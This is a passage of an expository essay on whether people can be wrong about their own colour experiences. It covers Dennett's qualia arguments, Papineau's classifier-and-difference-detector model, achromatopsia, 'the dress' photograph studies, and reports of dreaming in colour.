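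Dennett points out that a malicious surgeon could produce the effect in two ways. The surgeon could reverse the signals early in the visual system, for example in the optic nerve, so that grass now produces the experience that tomatoes used to produce. Or the surgeon could leave vision alone and reverse the links through which the person compares today's colours with remembered ones. Grass then produces the same experience as before, but the person now associates that experience with tomatoes and so takes the grass to be red. Either way, the person sincerely says that the grass has turned red.

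The person in this example needs memory to compare today's experience with yesterday's, much as two people would need some kind of cable between their heads to compare what they see. If the link may have changed, the comparison can't show which end is different.

Dennett uses such cases against qualia, the name philosophers give to the felt qualities of experience, such as the way coffee tastes to someone or the way grass looks. He takes the traditional idea to be that qualia are impossible to put into words, intrinsic (not dependent on relations to anything else, including a person's reactions), private, and directly known to the person who has them. One can reconstruct the argument as follows:

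1. In one case a person's experience of grass has changed, and in the other only the person's memory of it has.
2. The person makes the same judgements in both cases.
3. So introspection alone can't tell the person whether the experience has changed.
4. If people knew their qualia directly, they could tell by introspection whether those qualia had changed overnight.
5. So people don't know their qualia directly.
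6. Qualia are by definition things that people know directly, so there are no qualia.

The tasters give us an argument against the idea that qualia are intrinsic. Chase tells his wife that the coffee tastes the same but he no longer likes it, and begins to agree when she replies that disliking it changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker may say that nobody could like the taste of a first sip, and that beer tastes different once you enjoy it. If liking is part of the taste, then taste depends on people's reactions and isn't intrinsic, but if liking is separate, people are poor judges of whether a taste has stayed the same. Dennett thinks the ordinary idea of "how it tastes to me" leaves unclear which of these is meant, and concludes that "there simply are no qualia at all". In his view, conscious experience has properties, but none of the special kind that philosophers have described.

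### Three replies

The fourth step of the reconstructed argument is open to doubt. Someone can know what a thermometer reads now without knowing whether it read the same yesterday, and learning that yesterday's notes are unreliable is no reason to doubt today's reading. Similarly, someone who can't tell whether grass looked like this yesterday may still know how it looks now. The surgeon's victims are wrong, or at least unsure, about how a present colour compares with a remembered one. If the surgeon altered only the links to memory, the victim is also wrong to call the grass red, because applying the word relies on a remembered standard. Neither mistake shows that the victim has failed to register the present experience.

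Dennett anticipates the reply "I know how it is with me right now", and answers that there is no point in saying this if nothing follows about whether Chase or Sanborn is right. He quotes Wittgenstein's joke about a man who claims to know how tall he is and proves it by putting his hand on top of his head. But some judgements about the present are informative even though they do not settle what happened overnight. The victim can say that the grass looks more like the rug than like the curtains, or that one leaf looks darker than another, and an experimenter can check these judgements against how the victim sets a dial.

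A defender of qualia can also grant that people make mistakes about them. Bredo Johnsen does so in *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* (1997), where he describes the theory of qualia as simply the view that perception normally gives rise to personal, subjective sensory qualities. People could have such qualities and still misjudge them. Dennett himself says he knows of no recent writer on qualia who thinks people can't be wrong about cases like Chase's, so the view he attacks must be about how people know qualia, not about whether they are ever mistaken. A defender who says that people know their present qualia directly but fallibly, and past ones only through memory, can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth.

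The third reply is that outside evidence can distinguish the two operations. A physiologist who examined the victim might find reversed signals in the optic nerve, or a normal optic nerve and altered links to memory. Dennett accepts that such evidence exists, but thinks it would not be enough in another example, in which a surgeon reverses Chase's sense of taste and he gradually adapts until he behaves exactly as he did before. If physiologists traced the adaptation to a change in how he compares tastes with memories, one could still say that sugar tastes wrong to him but he has adjusted his memories to fit. One could also say that the comparison happens before the taste becomes conscious, so sugar tastes as it always did. Dennett thinks that neither the physiology nor Chase's own opinion could decide between these interpretations.

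With the red grass, introspection can't settle the matter but an examination probably could, so there is a fact that the victim doesn't know. With the adapted taster, perhaps no evidence could ever settle how sugar tastes to him. But this shows that there is no fact about it only if we accept something like verificationism, the view that a claim states a fact only if something could count as evidence for or against it. Most philosophers now reject verificationism as a general principle, partly because some facts about the past may have left no trace.

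Dennett could rely on a weaker principle, that we shouldn't believe in properties that explain nothing. This is reasonable if we posit qualia to explain why people behave and speak as they do. But many phenomenal realists, who think that experiences really have the felt qualities they seem to have, would say they believe in these qualities because they are acquainted with them, not because they need them to explain behaviour. The argument then depends on whether people know their present experience, which cases of faulty memory do not settle. Also, the adapted taster might be a borderline case. It can be unclear whether sugar tastes the same to him even when it clearly tastes of something.

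### Telling a changed look from a changed memory

Experimenters can sometimes distinguish the two over a few seconds. The simplest method is to compare a person's answers when patches are shown together with their answers when the same patches are shown one after the other. If the person makes an error only when there is a delay, the cause is probably something that happened after the first patch disappeared.

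Olkkonen and Allred used this method with patches on different backgrounds. A green patch on blue usually looks yellower than the same patch on grey, and this effect was large when people saw both patches together. With a two-second gap between the patches, the effect was on average only 42 per cent of the size predicted from the separate effects of the background and the delay. Both backgrounds stayed on the screen throughout, so they should have influenced the look of the first patch about equally in both conditions. The memory of that look probably weakened instead. Olkkonen and Allred suggest that people also estimate the light falling on each patch, and that this estimate drifts towards an average in memory, as the colour does.

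They describe their result as an effect on colour appearance, but they define a patch's appearance as the hue that people in the test are equally likely to call bluer or yellower than the patch. By that definition, a change in memory counts as a change in appearance, even if the patch looked the same while people could see it.

In another condition, they showed two slightly yellower patches for half a second in the middle of the delay, and people's matches shifted towards yellow. The extra patches came too late to change how the first patch had looked, but they may have altered people's memory of it or their idea of the average colour in the experiment. Because the extra patches appeared in the same places as the patches being compared, they could also have made the eye less sensitive to yellow. The second patch would then have looked bluer, so people would have needed a yellower one for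 a match. Showing the extra patches elsewhere on the screen would help to separate these explanations.

To find out whether someone's colour vision has changed over years, experimenters need a measurement that does not rely on the person's memory. They could, for example, ask the person to mix red and green light until the mixture matches a yellow light, write down the setting, and repeat the test a decade later. Both lights are in view during each test, so the person never has to remember a colour. A large change in the setting would be good evidence that the person's eyes had changed, whatever the person remembered. A wall-owner in Sanborn's position, who blames his eyes for the dull green, could use this test to support his story.

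He could conclude much less from an unchanged setting. Two lights match in this test because they affect the eye's light-sensitive cells in the same way, so they will go on matching whatever happens later in the visual system. If a surgeon swapped every red signal for a green one beyond those cells, the patient would mix the lights as before. Tests of which colours a person can tell apart would detect a partial or uneven change, since some pairs would become easier to distinguish and others harder. But a perfectly regular swap would change none of these results, and detecting it would require both physiology and a theory of which brain states go with which experiences.

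## Registering a colour and detecting a difference as separate processes

People's trouble with remembered colours looks like a failure of memory because they do so well when both patches are in view. They can distinguish over a million surfaces side by side, and philosophers usually infer from this that they have over a million different colour experiences. On this view, someone who sees that two adjacent patches differ must have a different experience of each and then notice that the experiences differ.

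Papineau rejects this inference. He thinks vision can detect a colour difference much as a pan balance shows which of two stones is heavier without measuring the weight of either. If so, the million surfaces show how sensitive people are to colour differences, but not how many different experiences they can have of single patches.

### A classifier and a difference detector

On Papineau's model, colour experience comes from two processes. A surface classifier puts each surface into one of a limited number of categories, such as orange, navy blue or olive green. Papineau uses a hundred categories for illustration, but the true number would depend on how the brain is organised and would probably vary, so a painter might have many more than other people. A difference detector subtracts the light of one surface from the light of an adjacent one, perhaps separately for red against green, yellow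 against blue and bright against dark, and passes on only the difference.

Suppose we number a series of oranges, each just noticeably different from the next when the two are side by side. A viewer sees orange 23 on the left and orange 24 on the right. The classifier puts both in the category orange, and the detector registers that the left patch is slightly redder. The viewer then sees oranges 27 and 28, and the classifier and detector respond in the same way. According to the model, the two pairs look just the same, although all four patches are different. On the usual view, the pairs must look different, because each orange produces its own experience. Papineau asks us to imagine a friend telling us about a pair we can't see. The friend says that both patches are orange, and that the left one is redder, less yellow, less saturated and brighter. Papineau thinks we would then know everything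 about the colours that we could learn by looking.

When a clear orange is beside a clear yellow, the classifier gives two categories and the detector registers a large difference. An orange and a yellow that are almost the same are more of a problem, and matching chains contain such pairs.

Papineau thinks the brain needs both processes because colour vision has two main uses. One is recognising things, such as a ripe cherry or one's own scarf. A hundred categories are enough for this, and a million would make it harder, since ripe cherries differ slightly in colour. The other use is finding the edges of objects, which requires as much sensitivity as possible. Differences in wavelength are often a better guide to edges than differences in brightness, because a shadow changes the amount of light much more than its mixture of wavelengths.

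The model also explains why a red wall half in shadow can look the same red all over although we see that the two halves differ. The classifier puts both halves in the same category, while the detector registers a difference between them. But this is only weak support, because the wall could be explained equally well if a surface had one look for its paint and another for the light on it.

### Two ways of being indiscriminable

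The contradiction in a matching chain depends on the premise that two patches look the same if and only if their looks are identical. Papineau rejects this premise and distinguishes two senses of "indiscriminable". Two patches are indiscriminable singly if the classifier puts them in the same category when each appears alone, and indiscriminable side by side if the detector registers no difference when they are adjacent.

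Two patches are indiscriminable singly when they share a category, so this relation is transitive. A row that starts in one category and ends in another must switch somewhere, so its neighbours cannot all match. Being indiscriminable side by side is not transitive, because the detector does not respond to small differences, and these can add up to a large one. A program that matches numbers within a tolerance behaves the same way. In a row of patches that are all orange, the two ends look different when they are adjacent, yet every patch produces the same response when it appears alone. The viewer does not have a series of slightly different looks that would have to be both identical and different.

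A row of patches running from orange to yellow is harder to explain. Suppose patch 14 looks orange and patch 15 looks yellow when someone sees them one at a time, but the difference between them is too small for the detector when they are side by side. A person looking at both might then see an orange patch beside a yellow one and also see no difference in colour. Papineau doesn't rule this out, since vision sometimes gives conflicting results. After watching a waterfall, for example, people can see nearby rocks as moving and yet as staying where they are.

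But Papineau suspects that the classifier puts adjacent patches in the same category whenever the detector finds no difference between them. Someone who went along the row in pairs might see patches 14 and 15 as both orange, and then 15 and 16 as both yellow. Patch 15 would look different depending on which neighbour it was paired with, as some other solutions to the puzzle also say. Papineau can at least explain why it would match each neighbour in turn, though the explanation is a conjecture about how the two processes interact.

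The model leaves out noise, but if the detector's subtraction varied randomly from one glance to the next, the detector would produce the same scores as the noisy row described earlier. So we can't tell from those scores whether people compare two looks or detect a difference directly.

### Cells that respond to colour edges

Papineau cites findings about the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes, as evidence for the difference detector. Many cells there are double-opponent, meaning they respond when adjacent regions send contrasting colour signals, such as redder on one side and greener on the other. Many respond only to edges at a particular angle. Their activity indicates where the colour changes, but not which colours lie on either side.

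The evidence for the classifier is less clear. In the 1970s Semir Zeki found cells in V4, a later visual area of the monkey brain, that responded to a surface's colour even when the lighting changed. Researchers disagree about which human area corresponds to V4, and V4 may also process shape.

Later work supports a close link between colour and edges. *Colour Relations in Form* (Davies, 2020) reviews findings that the vast majority of cells in the first two visual areas of the cortex respond to both colour and orientation, to varying degrees. Davies argues that vision can represent one region as redder than another without representing the colour of either, much as contour lines can show that one place is ten metres higher than another without giving the height of either.

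This doesn't settle how many colours people experience. Double-opponent cells show that the brain computes differences early, but it could use those differences to work out a finely graded colour for each surface. Davies notes that the order of processing is harder to establish if later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Papineau concedes that many of these cells mix red–green, yellow–blue and brightness signals, so the detector might register that two patches differ without registering which is redder.

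Experiments with people who have normal vision suggest that edges have an appearance of their own. In 1927 the psychologist Susanne Liebmann studied coloured figures that were exactly as bright as their backgrounds. Their outlines looked blurred and "jellylike", with the softest edges for blue against green and the hardest for blue against red. The size of the colour difference doesn't fully explain this, because the edges still look different when the blue–green and red–blue pairs are equally easy to tell apart. Davies takes this as evidence that people see what kind of colour difference an edge marks, although they rarely describe edges that way.

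### Seeing edges without seeing hues

If the classifier and the detector are separate, brain damage should sometimes destroy one and spare the other. Papineau thinks this happens in cerebral achromatopsia, a loss of colour vision caused by damage to the cortex rather than the eyes. Patients report seeing only black, white and grey, but some can still see a boundary between two surfaces that differ in wavelength but not brightness.

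Researchers have studied one such patient, known as MS, in detail. In an experiment that Robert Kentridge and colleagues reported in 2004, MS looked at three discs on a yellow background and had to pick the odd one out. Two were red and one was green, or the reverse, and all three contrasted equally with the background. MS was right on 80 of 96 trials, where guessing would have got about 32 right. He said the edges of the discs looked different.

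When the experimenters put a black ring around each disc, his score fell to chance. This fits the idea that he was using the edges, but the rings created new edges, red against black and green against black, which he apparently couldn't tell apart. A large difference in brightness seems to hide the difference in colour from him. Similarly, in earlier tests he could find a coloured square among grey ones when their luminance ranged from about 19 to 38 candelas per square metre, but not when it ranged from almost zero to 122. Yet he easily found a large cross made of many coloured squares even when brightness varied widely.

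MS doesn't seem to be guessing from information he isn't conscious of, as people with blindsight do when they deny seeing anything but still do better than chance. Experimenters have to urge such people to guess, whereas MS needed no urging and drew the shape of the cross with his finger. Davies replies to the suggestion that MS sees faint or unfamiliar colours by pointing out that patients with complete achromatopsia describe the world as drab and grey, not as oddly coloured. Also, when MS arranged coloured chips in order of hue, he did no better than someone responding at random. If he saw unfamiliar colours, his arrangement should have shown some order.

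Papineau also cites patients with the opposite loss, who still see hues but can't make out shapes. When the lighting changes, the colours of things seem to them to change, perhaps because they can't tell which regions belong to one surface. These cases are less tidy than the model, since many patients have only partial losses, often together with other problems.

The patients are good evidence that people can detect a colour difference without seeing the colours. They are much weaker evidence that people with normal vision have only about a hundred responses to single surfaces, because someone could have both a detector like the one MS seems to have kept and a million different colour experiences.

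### Poor comparison without forgetting

If the classifier has few categories, people may do badly at comparing colours seen one after the other even when they forget nothing. Someone who sees orange 23 now and orange 27 in a minute would have the same response to both, so they could remember the first response perfectly and still be unable to tell that the colour has changed. On the usual view, they had two different experiences and forgot the details of the first. Papineau allows that people may also forget some details, but thinks this need not be the whole explanation.

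Other evidence doesn't clearly favour either view. People remember colours better when they have names for them, which could be because names help them keep a colour in mind or because learning names gives them more categories to begin with.

The classifier's categories are too wide to explain how well people compare colours after a short delay. If a hundred categories covered a million distinguishable surfaces, each would contain 10,000. Colours vary in hue, saturation and lightness, so a category equally wide in all three would be about 21 just noticeable steps across. Yet in Olkkonen and Allred's experiment, a two-second delay made the difference observers needed to tell colours apart only about 1.6 times as large. Even a thousand categories would be too wide, at about ten steps each.

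Papineau could reply that practice might have given these observers finer categories for the greens, or that the detector could have registered how each green differed from its background. On the second reply, the detector would have to register the size of differences quite exactly. A patch on a grey background could then produce almost as many experiences as there are colours we can tell apart from grey, and the limit of a hundred would apply only to patches seen without surroundings, which are very rare.

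One could test the model by showing oranges 23 and 24 side by side, and a second or two later showing either the same pair or oranges 27 and 28. If Papineau is right, people should be unable to say whether the colours have changed, as long as the detector can't pick up the change from one pair to the next. Papineau thinks the brain may have cells that detect such changes when colours follow one another very quickly, so the gap between pairs would have to be long enough to prevent this but short enough to limit forgetting.

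### Whether experience is finer than our concepts

The number of colours people experience also matters in a debate about concepts. Conceptualists about colour hold that differences in what colour experiences are like go no further than differences in the concepts the person applies. English has eleven basic colour words, so this may seem obviously false. A more careful argument against it uses pairs of colours that people can tell apart side by side but not one after the other. Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, calls it the Diachronic Indistinguishability Argument and credits it to Raffman, who published it in 1995. Mandik adds that Sean Kelly argued along similar lines in 2001, though perhaps without relying on experiments. For two such blues, it goes roughly as follows:

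1. Seen at different times, the two blues produce different experiences.
2. Someone who has a concept of the first blue can remember it until the second appears.
3. If conceptualism is true, anyone who has the experience particular to the first blue has a concept of that blue.
4. People who can't tell the second blue from the first have not remembered the first.
5. So they had the experience particular to the first blue without a concept of it, and conceptualism is false.

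Some conceptualists reply that a person looking at the first blue can think of it as "that shade". Critics doubt that this is a real concept. Someone who holds up a paint chip, says "let's use this colour" and then drops the chip into a pile of similar ones may have no idea which chip it was.

Mandik instead rejects the first premise, using the philosopher David Rosenthal's distinction between comparative concepts, such as "redder than that", and noncomparative ones, such as "red". A person who sees the two blues together can apply "light blue" to both and "darker than" to one. A person who sees them at different times may apply only "light blue" each time, and so have two experiences that are alike. Because people can combine a few simple concepts in many ways, they may have enough concepts for every difference they experience.

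This reply works only if a patch looks different alone than beside another, which is plausible because surroundings often change how colours look. But an experimenter could show the blues only in pairs, first with the darker one on the left and then with it on the right, and ask whether the right-hand colour is the same as before. Mandik answers that "light blue" does not specify a shade, just as someone can remember that John wore a light blue shirt without remembering which shade it was. People would then be unsure whether two colours were the same, which Mandik thinks is more realistic than saying that they judge them to be the same.

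Papineau reaches a similar position by a different argument. He argues that if people have only a hundred or so responses to single surfaces, they need only that many concepts, plus a few for differences. Both replies deny that the two blues produce different experiences when people see them separately. Anyone who thinks people forget the first blue can still hold that the experiences differ.

In *Do We Conceptualize Every Color We Consciously Discriminate?*, Berger objects that people can have a concept without using it. Someone who has the concept of cherry red may see something cherry red and think of it only as red. So even if Mandik has shown that people have enough concepts, it doesn't follow that they apply one to every colour they experience. Berger gives the example of someone who wakes up confused and experiences a flash of red before they can think about it.

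If Berger's description is right, the flash is a colour experience without a colour concept. The person could perhaps register that it was like this without classifying it. But a conceptualist can say the brain applied the concept "red" automatically, before the person had time for deliberate thought. The person's later report can't settle this, because they have to classify the flash as red to report it. Berger concedes that it is unclear what experiment could settle it.

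Mandik (2017), in *The Myth of Color Sensations*, later defended the more radical view that there are no colour sensations, meaning mental states that involve no concepts and explain how people tell colours apart. The argument uses Adelson's checker-shadow picture. Before the brain recognises the shadow, it must give squares A and B either the same sensation or different ones. If the sensations are the same, they don't explain why A looks darker than B. If they are different, the brain seems to have allowed for the shadow before recognising it.

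The second possibility is less strange than Mandik suggests, because if contrast explains the illusion, A and B look different whether or not the brain has recognised a shadow. Valenti and Firestone's experiments cast doubt on Mandik's other main example, the grey banana.

### How exact a single shade looks

The idea that people have only coarse responses to single colours seems to conflict with introspection. When we look at one orange chip, it seems to have a particular shade, not just to be orange. Raffman made this point with pure hues, such as a yellow with no trace of red or green. We have an exact concept of pure yellow but only a vague one of dark reddish orange. If experience were only as exact as our concepts, the pure yellow should look more definite than the reddish orange, but it doesn't.

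Mandik replies that the two may fail to look different in this respect only because we don't apply the concept of exactness to our experiences. Someone who hears a man's voice in the next room believes that some particular man is there without having any particular man in mind. Likewise, an experience might represent a chip as having some exact shade without representing which one.

This shows that introspection could mislead us about how exact our experience is, but not that it does. If it does, that is a problem for anyone who trusts introspection. A person who judges that the chip looks exactly like this, and not like the next orange in the series, would be mistaken about a single present experience, although only about how detailed it is and not about what colour it seems to be.

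Another dispute concerns the similarity of colours. In a 2021 book, Papineau argued that blue surfaces reflect light much as green ones do and quite differently from purple ones, although experiences of blue are more like experiences of purple than of green. He concluded that the character of these experiences depends on the perceiver and not on how surfaces reflect light.

Byrne (2023), in *Papineau on Sensory Experience*, replies that things are always similar in some respect. Blue can be more like purple in colour and more like green in its optical properties, so the facts about similarity are compatible with the view that colours are reflectances. Byrne also doubts that anyone will find brain states whose similarities match those of the colours, as Papineau's view requires. Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, agrees that colours are physical properties but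 says his target was the claim that those properties are literally part of the experience.

The two-process model doesn't depend on this dispute, because Papineau set aside the question of what colours are when presenting it. But the model has trouble explaining similarity between colours. People who see blue, purple and green on different days can still judge that blue is more like purple than like green. The detector can't explain this judgement, because it needs adjacent patches. The classifier can't either if its outputs are like a hundred numbered boxes, since the experience in one box would be no more like that in a second than that in a third.

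The classifier's outputs must therefore have some order. Papineau can accept this, and he does accept that people can estimate how much red or yellow there is in a colour of the spectrum. He thinks such estimates are too rough to require more than a few dozen different responses. If people turned out to be much more precise at judging single patches, the classifier would need many more outputs, and the model would differ much less from the usual view.

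### Differences that people register directly

On the usual view, someone who judges that orange 23 looks redder than orange 24 compares two experiences. If Papineau is right, the person has an experience of the pair that already includes the difference, and can judge that the experience is like this. This judgement is a case of registering, even though it concerns two patches. The same words, "the left one looks redder", could express a comparison if the person had to look from one patch to another across the room.

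Papineau notes that people get much worse at seeing small colour differences as the patches move further apart. In the checker-shadow picture, B touches the darker squares around it, so a viewer may register directly that B is lighter than they are. A and B don't touch, so to judge that A looks darker than B, the viewer probably has to compare two responses, perhaps dark grey and light grey. A judgement about one patch can also be a comparison, as when someone judges that a chip looks the same as it did a minute ago.

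MS could detect a difference between colours without seeing two different colours. In a 1991 experiment, Charles Heywood and colleagues showed him rows of equally bright coloured squares, and he could tell rows arranged in order of colour from rows in random order. His replies indicated that he did this by detecting edges between squares that otherwise looked identical to him. If he said that two squares looked the same and that there was an edge between them, he could be right about both.

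On Papineau's model, a viewer who says that neighbouring patches in a matching chain look the same may be introspecting correctly. The detector has registered no difference, so the viewer experiences none. Fallibilists think instead that the viewer has compared the two looks wrongly.

However, the model implies that people are wrong if they say they have two different colour experiences whenever they see two different shades of orange. Papineau thinks they get this idea from treating vision as a picture made of coloured points, not from introspection. He argues that if differences entered experience directly, things would seem to us just as they do now. But then we can't tell by introspection which account is true, and a person could be right about what it is like to see two shades of orange without knowing whether that experience contains two colour responses or one response and a difference.

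## Errors in reporting a single colour experience

A person who is wrong about whether two patches match may still be right about how each one looks. A report about one colour involves no such comparison, so a mistake in it might be a mistake about the experience itself. The evidence usually consists of conflicting reports, as when two people describe the same photograph differently, or one person describes it differently on different days. The experiences may have differed, in which case nobody is wrong about their own. Someone may also have misjudged their experience, or everyone may have judged correctly but some people used the wrong word.

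### The dress

In February 2015, Cecilia Bleasdale used her phone to photograph a dress in an English shop. The picture spread around the world because some people saw a white dress with gold trim while others, looking at the same screen, saw a blue dress with black trim. The real dress is blue and black. Most people call the pixels blue and brown when they see them on their own, which matches neither description.

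Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015), in *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, asked 1,401 people to fill in the two colours in "this is a … and … dress". Of these, 57 per cent answered blue and black, 30 per cent white and gold, and 11 per cent blue and brown. Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, surveyed 13,417 people online, in two runs a year apart, and found that white and gold was more common than blue and black. In the first run, 59 per cent said that they had originally seen white and gold, and 27 per cent blue and black. In the second run, the figures were 56 and 31 per cent.

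The surveys differ in ways that could explain this. Wallisch asked how the dress had looked at first sight, and most people whose view of it later changed went from white and gold to blue and black. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues asked how it looked at the time of the survey, and showed the picture at about a third of its original size. In their follow-up, more people saw white and gold when the picture was larger.

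### Assumptions about the lighting

The usual explanation is that people's visual systems make different assumptions about the lighting. As with the squares in Adelson's picture, different combinations of surface and lighting could have sent the same light to the eye. The table gives an invented example, with one figure each for long-wavelength light (towards the red end of the spectrum) and short-wavelength light (towards the blue end).

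| Part of the dress | Light it sends (long, short) | Share reflected under dim bluish light (60, 80) | Share reflected under bright yellowish light (240, 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fabric | 45, 60 | 0.75, 0.75 (white) | 0.19, 0.38 (dark blue) |
| Trim | 30, 18 | 0.50, 0.23 (gold) | 0.13, 0.11 (nearly black) |

It is hard to choose between these from the photograph, because its upper part suggests daylight and its lower part suggests artificial light. Wallisch asked people whether the dress was in shadow, which would make the light on it bluish. The share who had seen white and gold varied with the answer by about 20 percentage points in the first run and 40 in the second. People who thought the light was natural were also more likely to have seen white and gold.

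These beliefs could result from how the dress looks instead of causing it, since someone who sees a white dress may conclude that it must be in shadow. Experiments are better evidence. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues put the dress on a model in a scene and tinted everything, including the model's skin, to suggest either cool or warm light. Most people then saw white and gold in the cool scene and blue and black in the warm one, whatever they had seen before. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, scrambled the photograph, which removes much of the information about lighting. This reduced the difference between 24 people who saw white and gold and 24 who saw blue and black. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, influenced what people saw by first changing their assumptions about the lighting.

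The source of the assumptions is less clear. Wallisch proposed that early risers see more daylight and so expect bluish light, while people who stay up late expect yellowish lamplight. In both runs, self-described early risers were more likely to have seen white and gold. *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests* reports no such link, but with only 52 observers it could easily have missed a modest one.

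### Whether the dress really looks different

Everyone might see the same pale blue when they look at the dress, but some might call it white because they are thinking about the colour of the cloth itself, as people call a sheet white at dusk. They would then disagree about the dress or about words, but their experiences would be alike.

To test this, Lafer-Sousa and colleagues asked people to match the colours of four places on the dress from a full range of colours, without naming them. For the pixels that look blue on their own, people who had said "white and gold" chose whiter colours than people who had said "blue and black". For the brown pixels, the first group chose more golden colours and the second chose blacker ones. The choices formed three clusters, which matched the three common descriptions.

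These choices are evidence that the dress looked different to different people, though someone who had just called it white might pick a white swatch to be consistent, or to match the colour they think the cloth is rather than how it looks. *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress* used a task that did not ask about the dress. Observers adjusted a sphere in the scene until it looked white. When the sphere was in the foreground, people who saw the dress as white tended to make the sphere bluer than people who saw the dress as blue did. We would expect this if the first group saw the scene as lit by bluer light.

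Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Parkosadze (2020), in *How stable is perception in #TheDress and #TheShoe?*, hid large parts of the photograph behind black shapes. Most people who had never seen the photograph before said they saw white and gold, and most of them still said so after the shapes disappeared. Some may only have stuck to the words they had used first, as people sometimes do when they name the colours in a series. But it would be a strange coincidence if habits with words also explained the results with the swatches, the sphere and the lighting. The simplest account of all these results is that the dress looks different to different people.

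Observers probably divide less sharply than the two famous descriptions, "blue and black" and "white and gold", suggest. In *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests*, 31 per cent of the 52 observers gave mixed answers such as "blue and orange" or "periwinkle gold". People who had seen the photograph before used fewer different descriptions than newcomers, so the public argument may have taught them which answers to choose from. This would have affected how they classified the colours, and it could also have influenced how the dress looked to them.

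### People who switched

Scientific American's *How "The Dress" Became an Illusion Unlike Any Other* points out that people often seem stuck with one version of the dress, whereas they can usually switch at will between the vase and the faces in the well-known ambiguous drawing. When Lafer-Sousa and colleagues tested 28 people again after three to five days, only three reported a switch. The colours that people picked out were less stable than their words, with a correlation between the two sessions of 0.4 for the blue areas and 0.6 for the brown ones, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Some people may have repeated what they had called the dress the first time, which is easier to remember than a position in a range of colours.

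Yet 45 per cent of the people who already knew the photograph said that it had switched at some point since they first saw it. In a 2017 study that Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues cite, about half reported at least one switch and about 12 per cent reported frequent ones. Switching at the rate seen over four days could produce figures this high. If 3 people in 28 switch in four days, and the chance stays the same, then 43 per cent will have switched at least once after five such periods, or about three weeks. With only 28 people, the true rate could be anywhere between about 2 and 28 per cent, so this doesn't prove that people remember correctly how the dress used to look, but it gives no reason to think that they misremember.

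Someone who says "white and gold" on Monday and "blue and black" on Friday may therefore be right both times about how the dress looks to them, though on Monday they are wrong about its actual colours. Such varying reports would count against introspection only if we had reason to think the look had stayed the same, and here the evidence suggests it changed.

### Colour in dreams

Schwitzgebel has argued that we do have such a reason in the case of dreams. In the 1930s, 1940s and 1950s most Americans who answered questions about it said that they rarely or never dreamed in colour. Since the 1960s most people have said that they do. Peels (2016), in *The empirical case against introspection*, reproduces a selection of Schwitzgebel's figures, which include the following:

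| Year | Method | People who reported dreaming in colour | Dreams said to contain colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Questionnaire | 26% | – |
| 1942 | Questionnaire | 29% | – |
| 1951 | Dream reports | – | 29% |
| 1953 | Questionnaire | 17% | – |
| 1962 | Waking people from REM sleep | 94% | 83% |
| 1966 | Dream reports | 81% | 41% |
| 1977 | Waking people from REM sleep | 89% | 62% |
| 1991 | Questionnaire | 74% | 74% |
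| 1992 | Waking people from REM sleep | – | 80% |
| 2003 | Questionnaire | 81% | – |

During REM sleep, people's eyes move rapidly and they often have vivid dreams. The 2003 questionnaire was Schwitzgebel's. In a 2008 study by Eva Murzyn, everyone reported some dreams in colour, and between 72 and 89 per cent of the dreams contained colour. A change of method can't explain the rise in reports of coloured dreams, because the rise appears even when we compare only the questionnaires.

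Most films were in black and white in the earlier period and in colour in the later one. Schwitzgebel thinks films are unlikely to have changed the dreams themselves, and infers that they changed people's beliefs about their dreams. If so, many people in one period or the other were wrong about whether they dreamed in colour.

Peels accepts for the sake of argument that the dreams stayed the same, but denies that this counts against introspection. Dreams are vague, hard to describe and harder to remember, and dreamers rarely stop to consider what their experience is like. People also fill in questionnaires long after the dream, so they rely on memory rather than introspection. Peels compares them to someone who enjoys a walk in a forest without thinking about how it looks, and then has to answer questions about the experience at home. Only people woken from REM sleep report on a dream that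 has just ended, and in those studies they mostly report colour.

Schwitzgebel had anticipated this. In 1915, long before anyone studied REM sleep, Madison Bentley woke people at random times of night and collected more reports of grey dreams than of coloured ones. The researchers of the 1940s and 1950s must sometimes have woken straight from a dream themselves. If those dreams had seemed coloured, the researchers would presumably have noticed the conflict with their data and said so.

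Peels replies that only 20 to 25 per cent of sleep is REM sleep, so most of Bentley's sleepers would have been reporting dreams that had ended some time before. Between 9 and 41 per cent of people in that period reported dreaming in colour, so the researchers would not have found a coloured dream of their own remarkable.

Peels is right that a questionnaire tests memory. To answer "do you dream in colour?", people have to recall many dreams and also generalise about them, and someone who can recall few details may rely on whatever a dream seems most like, such as a film. Peels's reply is less convincing as a defence of people's knowledge of their experience more broadly, because it allows that a large majority may have been mistaken, for decades, about something that happened to them every night.

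The figures also don't show what the dreams were like. A novel may describe a room without giving the colour of the curtains, and it would be wrong to infer that they are grey. If most things in many dreams likewise have no definite colour, people who said "black and white" and people who said "colour" may both have been using categories that suit pictures but not dreams. Or films may have changed people's dreams, in which case both generations could have been right.

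### Reporting a faint light in three ways

Dreams are an unusual case, and one could instead consider a present experience that someone is expecting and trying to report. Peels discusses an experiment by the psychologist Anthony Marcel in which people with normal vision looked at a fixed point while a light to the right of it sometimes became slightly brighter. If they felt that a light had come on, they had to blink, press a button and say "yes".

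The three answers often disagreed. Late in the experiment, people blinked on 78 per cent of the trials with a light and 30 per cent of those without one, but they said "yes" on 58 and 40 per cent, which is not much better than answering at random. On some trials, a person gave opposite answers with their eyes and their hand. When Marcel told them to guess, all three kinds of answer became more accurate, and people said "yes" on 80 per cent of the trials with a light and 25 per cent of those without.

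Most of these figures concern errors about the light rather than about the experience. Vision is noisy, so a person who says "yes" when there is no light may have experienced a flash and reported it truthfully. The opposite answers on a single trial are harder to explain. If there was one experience and both answers were sincere reports of it, one of them must have been false.

Peels replies first that the light was so faint and brief that almost any way of judging it would have been unreliable. The second reply is that preparing to blink may give a person better access to the light than preparing to speak, so the way of reporting may affect whether they have the experience at all. This explains differences between occasions better than it explains a disagreement on one occasion. A simpler reply to the latter is that light normally makes people blink, so some of the blinks may have been reactions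 to the light and not reports. Pressing a button doesn't have that problem, but in Marcel's figures it was also closer to the spoken answers, with 68 per cent correct detections and 33 per cent false ones.

### Colour at the edge of vision

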